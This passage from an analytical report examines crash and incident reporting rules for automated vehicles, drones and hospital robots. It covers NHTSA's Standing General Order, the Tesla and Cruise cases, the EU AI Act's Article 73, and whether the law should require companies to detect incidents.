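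NHTSA's questions to Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) show several ways such a system can fail. The agency asks about every relevant outage since August 2021, including failures in database searches and in the flow of data from cars. It asks which reports a communication fault in the cars' modules may have affected, and whether Tesla has finished searching the older data that its systems had missed. It also asks why Tesla didn't report a crash that killed four people and had appeared in a newspaper. Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025.

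Whether Tesla broke the rule could depend on where the fault was. If a car never sent its data, Tesla had received nothing, and the reporting period would have started only when it learned of the incident from another source. If the data arrived but a faulty search missed it, Tesla arguably had notice from the day it arrived, because the definition covers information "received" in any form and doesn't require anyone to have read it. On that reading, collecting data and searching it badly carries more legal risk than never collecting it.

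### Cruise's incomplete reports

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about six metres. Cruise staff soon knew about the dragging, but the company's written reports to NHTSA left it out. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video the day after the crash, but connection problems interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging.

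California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, it also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which is small for a company owned by General Motors. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise much more.

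Cruise was penalized for what it omitted. A company that had never detected the dragging could have filed the same account without lying. The case therefore supports strong penalties for incomplete reports, but such penalties don't address events that a company fails to detect.

### The 2026 renewal

In late 2024, Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order as "excessive" data collection, according to Engadget's summary of Reuters reporting. NHTSA kept the order in a lighter form for three years from April 2025.

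Under US law, nobody has to answer a federal request for information unless the White House budget office has approved it. NHTSA therefore asked in March 2026 for comments on renewing the approval for its reporting order, and received 14, most of them in favour. AAMVA, which represents state and provincial motor vehicle agencies, called the order the only mechanism of its kind in operation.

Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, wanted to drop driver assistance from the order, arguing that the human driver remains responsible. It also asked for a reporting deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days, and a window of 5 seconds instead of 30. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, uses a 5-second window and requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events they become aware of "as soon as practical".

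The shorter window would exclude some crashes that automation helped to cause. If a system drifts towards a barrier, the driver takes over, and the car spins and hits another vehicle eight seconds later, that crash would no longer have to be reported. NHTSA kept the 30-second window, partly so that new figures remain comparable with old ones. The Alliance makes a better argument about procedure, saying that an order that will soon cover most new cars should go through the normal process for making regulations. NHTSA plans to do that.

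Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argued that companies can avoid reporting by not collecting crash data, even while they use other data from the same cars to improve their products. It proposed that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its vehicles be required to identify and report incidents. It also objected that companies can ask to keep the written description of a crash confidential.

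NHTSA kept its definition of notice, saying that it already covers information from any source. This doesn't address the complaint about information that never arrives. The agency also declined to require reports of near misses because they would create extra work for companies. In May 2026, it announced that it would send the order to the budget office unchanged.

### Vehicles, drones and robots under other rules

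The rules elsewhere differ in which duties they impose and when the clock starts.

| Rules | Ability to detect | Duty to look | Deadline for serious events | Clock starts with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Standing General Order | No | No | 5 days | Notice |
| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Partly: data storage | Yes | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Partly: automatic logs | Yes | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Awareness |
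| EU aviation | Recorders on larger aircraft | For larger airliners | 72 hours | Awareness |
| US small drones | No | No | 10 days | The flight |
| California, vehicles on test | No general duty | No general duty | 10 days | The collision |
| US workplaces | No | No | 8 hours for a death | The employer learning of it |

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the text of **UN Regulation No. 185** on 24 June 2026, but it isn't yet law. A six-month objection period began with the notification of 30 July 2026 and ends in late January 2027. Unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, according to the United Nations. A country can also accept the regulation but give notice that it won't apply it yet.

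The draft comes closest of these rules to imposing all three duties on driverless cars, because it requires data storage, monitoring and reporting. Its weak point is the trigger for saving data, which may miss a collision with a pedestrian. If it did, a manufacturer that relied on that trigger alone would need another way to find the collision.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must report within 15 days of when it or, in some cases, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Other articles require automatic logs and a plan for monitoring systems after sale, so a provider can't rely on complaints alone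 to learn of incidents.

The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but Article 73 depends on the rules that define high-risk systems. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. If the hospital robot counts as high-risk, the 2028 date is more likely to apply. Road vehicles and aircraft, including drones, have their own EU laws and are mostly outside the Act.

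**Aviation and drones.** EU Regulation 376/2014 gives pilots and other staff 72 hours to report an occurrence after they become aware of it. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. EU airlines must also run flight data monitoring for most aeroplanes over 27 tonnes, examining recordings of routine flights for signs of danger. This is the clearest duty in any of these rules to look for danger. The programme must be non-punitive so that pilots don't see the recorder as a threat.

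Reporting requirements for small drones are much lighter. In the EU, an incident involving a drone that needs no certificate or operator declaration must be reported only if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if a crewed aircraft is involved. The US rule for small commercial drones requires a report of a serious injury, any loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. A small drone that loses its link and lands safely in a park would usually not have to be reported under either rule.

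California has long required companies testing automated vehicles to report any collision that causes damage, injury or death within 10 days of the collision. The deadline doesn't depend on when the company found out, so a company that detects a collision late has less time to report it. The state's newer forms also cover hard braking and system failures, so companies have to track some events that hurt nobody.

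**Workplace robots.** US employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. The rule applies whether or not a robot was the cause. It protects employees, so it would cover a nurse whose hand the robot crushed but not a patient with the same injury. Probably no rule in the table would require a report of the snagged drip line unless the patient suffered serious harm.

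### What must survive for an investigation

An authority that receives a report still needs records to find the cause, and in the Ford crashes these were missing or limited. In San Antonio, the module that controlled the hands-free system saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police photographs showed the car's hazard lights still flashing. Two Ford programs also received data from the car. One has no data from the last five and a half minutes before the impact. The other recorded until six seconds before the impact, but only limited data, such as the car's speed and whether the driver was looking at the road. In Philadelphia, the hands-free system's module recorded the crash, but kept only two seconds from before the impact, with very low-resolution camera images.

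Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. The NTSB said that without that help, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined whether the automation was on.

Investigators need a fuller record for a robot with a learned policy than a car's crash recorder provides. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a framework from the research organisation GovAI, sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include flaws in the training data, contextual factors include hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads, and cognitive factors are mistakes in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it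 used.

The framework is mainly about software agents, but it fits the drip line incident reasonably well. If the policy's training recordings contained no thin tubes, that is a system factor, and investigators could learn of it only from the supplier's documents. If a nurse had told the robot to hurry, they would find that in the instruction log. If the camera recorded the tube and the policy planned a path through it anyway, they would need the images and the planned movements from the same moment.

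Physical agents add the problem of reconstructing the scene. Winfield and Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously log sensor readings and the robot's internal state. For the hospital robot, a useful record would also include:

- the exact version of the policy and of each monitor
- the monitors' scores, including those below the alarm threshold
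- what the remote supervisor saw and did
- when each alert arrived, and on whose screen

The clocks have to agree as well. NTSB investigators had to align the times from two of the Ford's data sources before comparing them. If the robot's clock is three seconds ahead of the clock on the supervisor's console, the supervisor may seem to have ignored an alarm that hadn't yet appeared.

A supplier that updates its software every week may replace the failed version before anyone asks about it. Article 73 partly addresses this. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could conflict with the need for a quick repair, but the supplier can usually resolve this by keeping a full copy of the old version and taking the affected robots out of service.

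Records also have to last longer than it takes people to discover an incident. Ford took 32 days to learn of one of its fatal crashes, so a system that kept data for only 30 days would have deleted the evidence. The AI Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months. California law requires automated vehicles in public use to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Keeping everything for that long would be expensive and intrusive on a hospital ward, but keeping a few minutes of data around each alarm, protective stop and complaint would not.

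### Should the law require detection?

NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new cars with this level of driver assistance to notify their manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the order's reporting criteria. It also wants crash recorders to save whether the assistance was available and engaged, along with driver alerts and system faults. These are recommendations, and NHTSA doesn't have to follow them. Together they would create a duty to be able to detect, which the order lacks. The argument for such a duty has four premises:

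1. A regulator can act only on incidents that someone has noticed.
2. For many incidents, the company behind the machine is the only party that can notice them reliably.
3. When the duty to report depends on knowledge, a company that notices more takes on more work and more legal risk.
4. Companies can detect the most serious incidents at a reasonable cost.

If all four hold, the law should require companies to be able to detect serious incidents and to look for them.

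Almost by definition, someone must notice an incident before it can be reported, but that person needn't work for the company. NHTSA also uses police reports, complaints and news stories, from which it will learn of most fatal crashes.

For cars, the second is stronger than it seems. The police knew about the Philadelphia crash, but they needed help to establish what the automation was doing. The second is even stronger for a robot in a private home or beside a sleeping patient, where there may be no witness, and weaker on a crowded street, where bystanders have phones.

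The third premise is true but incomplete, because companies have other reasons to collect data. Data help them improve their products, find faults early and defend themselves in court. Tesla's thousands of reports show that a company can detect many crashes without a law requiring it to. The NTSB found that Ford had designed its data programs for other purposes, but didn't accuse it of avoiding knowledge. The case for a legal requirement doesn't depend on bad faith, though, because a company that never thought about detection misses the same crashes as one that chose not to know.

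The fourth premise holds for severe car crashes. Both Fords had an emergency-call system that could register a crash, although the system in the San Antonio car was probably switched off. The premise is much less certain for robots. A company can't buy a proven detector for every dangerous act on a ward, so it couldn't obey a law that required one.

**Cost** is the most common objection. NHTSA estimates that complying with the order takes 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, worth about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company. The Alliance says this is too low, because companies must review every crash they hear about, including those that turn out not to be reportable. It cites about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year. Even if each took two hours to review, reviewing them all would cost about $4.5 million at NHTSA's rates, or less than 30 cents for each new car sold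 in the United States. Sensors and data connections would add to that, but many cars already have them. A small robotics company with few machines would pay much more per robot, so there is good reason to begin with severe events.

A more serious objection is that a duty to look for every incident would give companies a reason to record everyone near their machines all the time. For a crash, the manufacturer needs only a short message with the time, the place, the air bag status and whether the automation was on, but finding near misses on a hospital ward takes video of patients. A law can limit the intrusion by naming the events to detect and requiring routine recordings to stay on the machine, with clips released only after a trigger. These limits would make some incidents harder to find, but accepting that may be the right choice for faint pulls and close passes.

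The hardest objection is that a badly designed duty could give companies more incentive to avoid learning about incidents. Consumer Reports would apply the duty to manufacturers that are technically able to monitor their vehicles, so a company could escape it by building cars that send less data. The NTSB's version is better in this respect because it requires the monitoring capability in every new car of the relevant type, which would make removing it illegal.

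A company could install a detector that meets the requirement but misses half the crashes. Someone would have to compare its reports with police records, insurance claims and complaints, and penalise detectors that perform worse than the company promised. Regulators could also follow aviation's example and be lenient with people who report their own mistakes, except for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Otherwise, the company that looks hardest for incidents will keep appearing to be the most dangerous, because it will report more of them.

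The case is therefore strong for a narrow duty covering deaths, serious injuries and collisions with people, where the events are clear and the necessary data are limited, but weak for a general duty to detect every incident. A sensible first rule for the hospital robot would require it to register any forceful contact with a person, save the data around that moment and alert someone who can check on the patient. The rule could be extended to snagged lines once a test rig has shown that a monitor can detect them.
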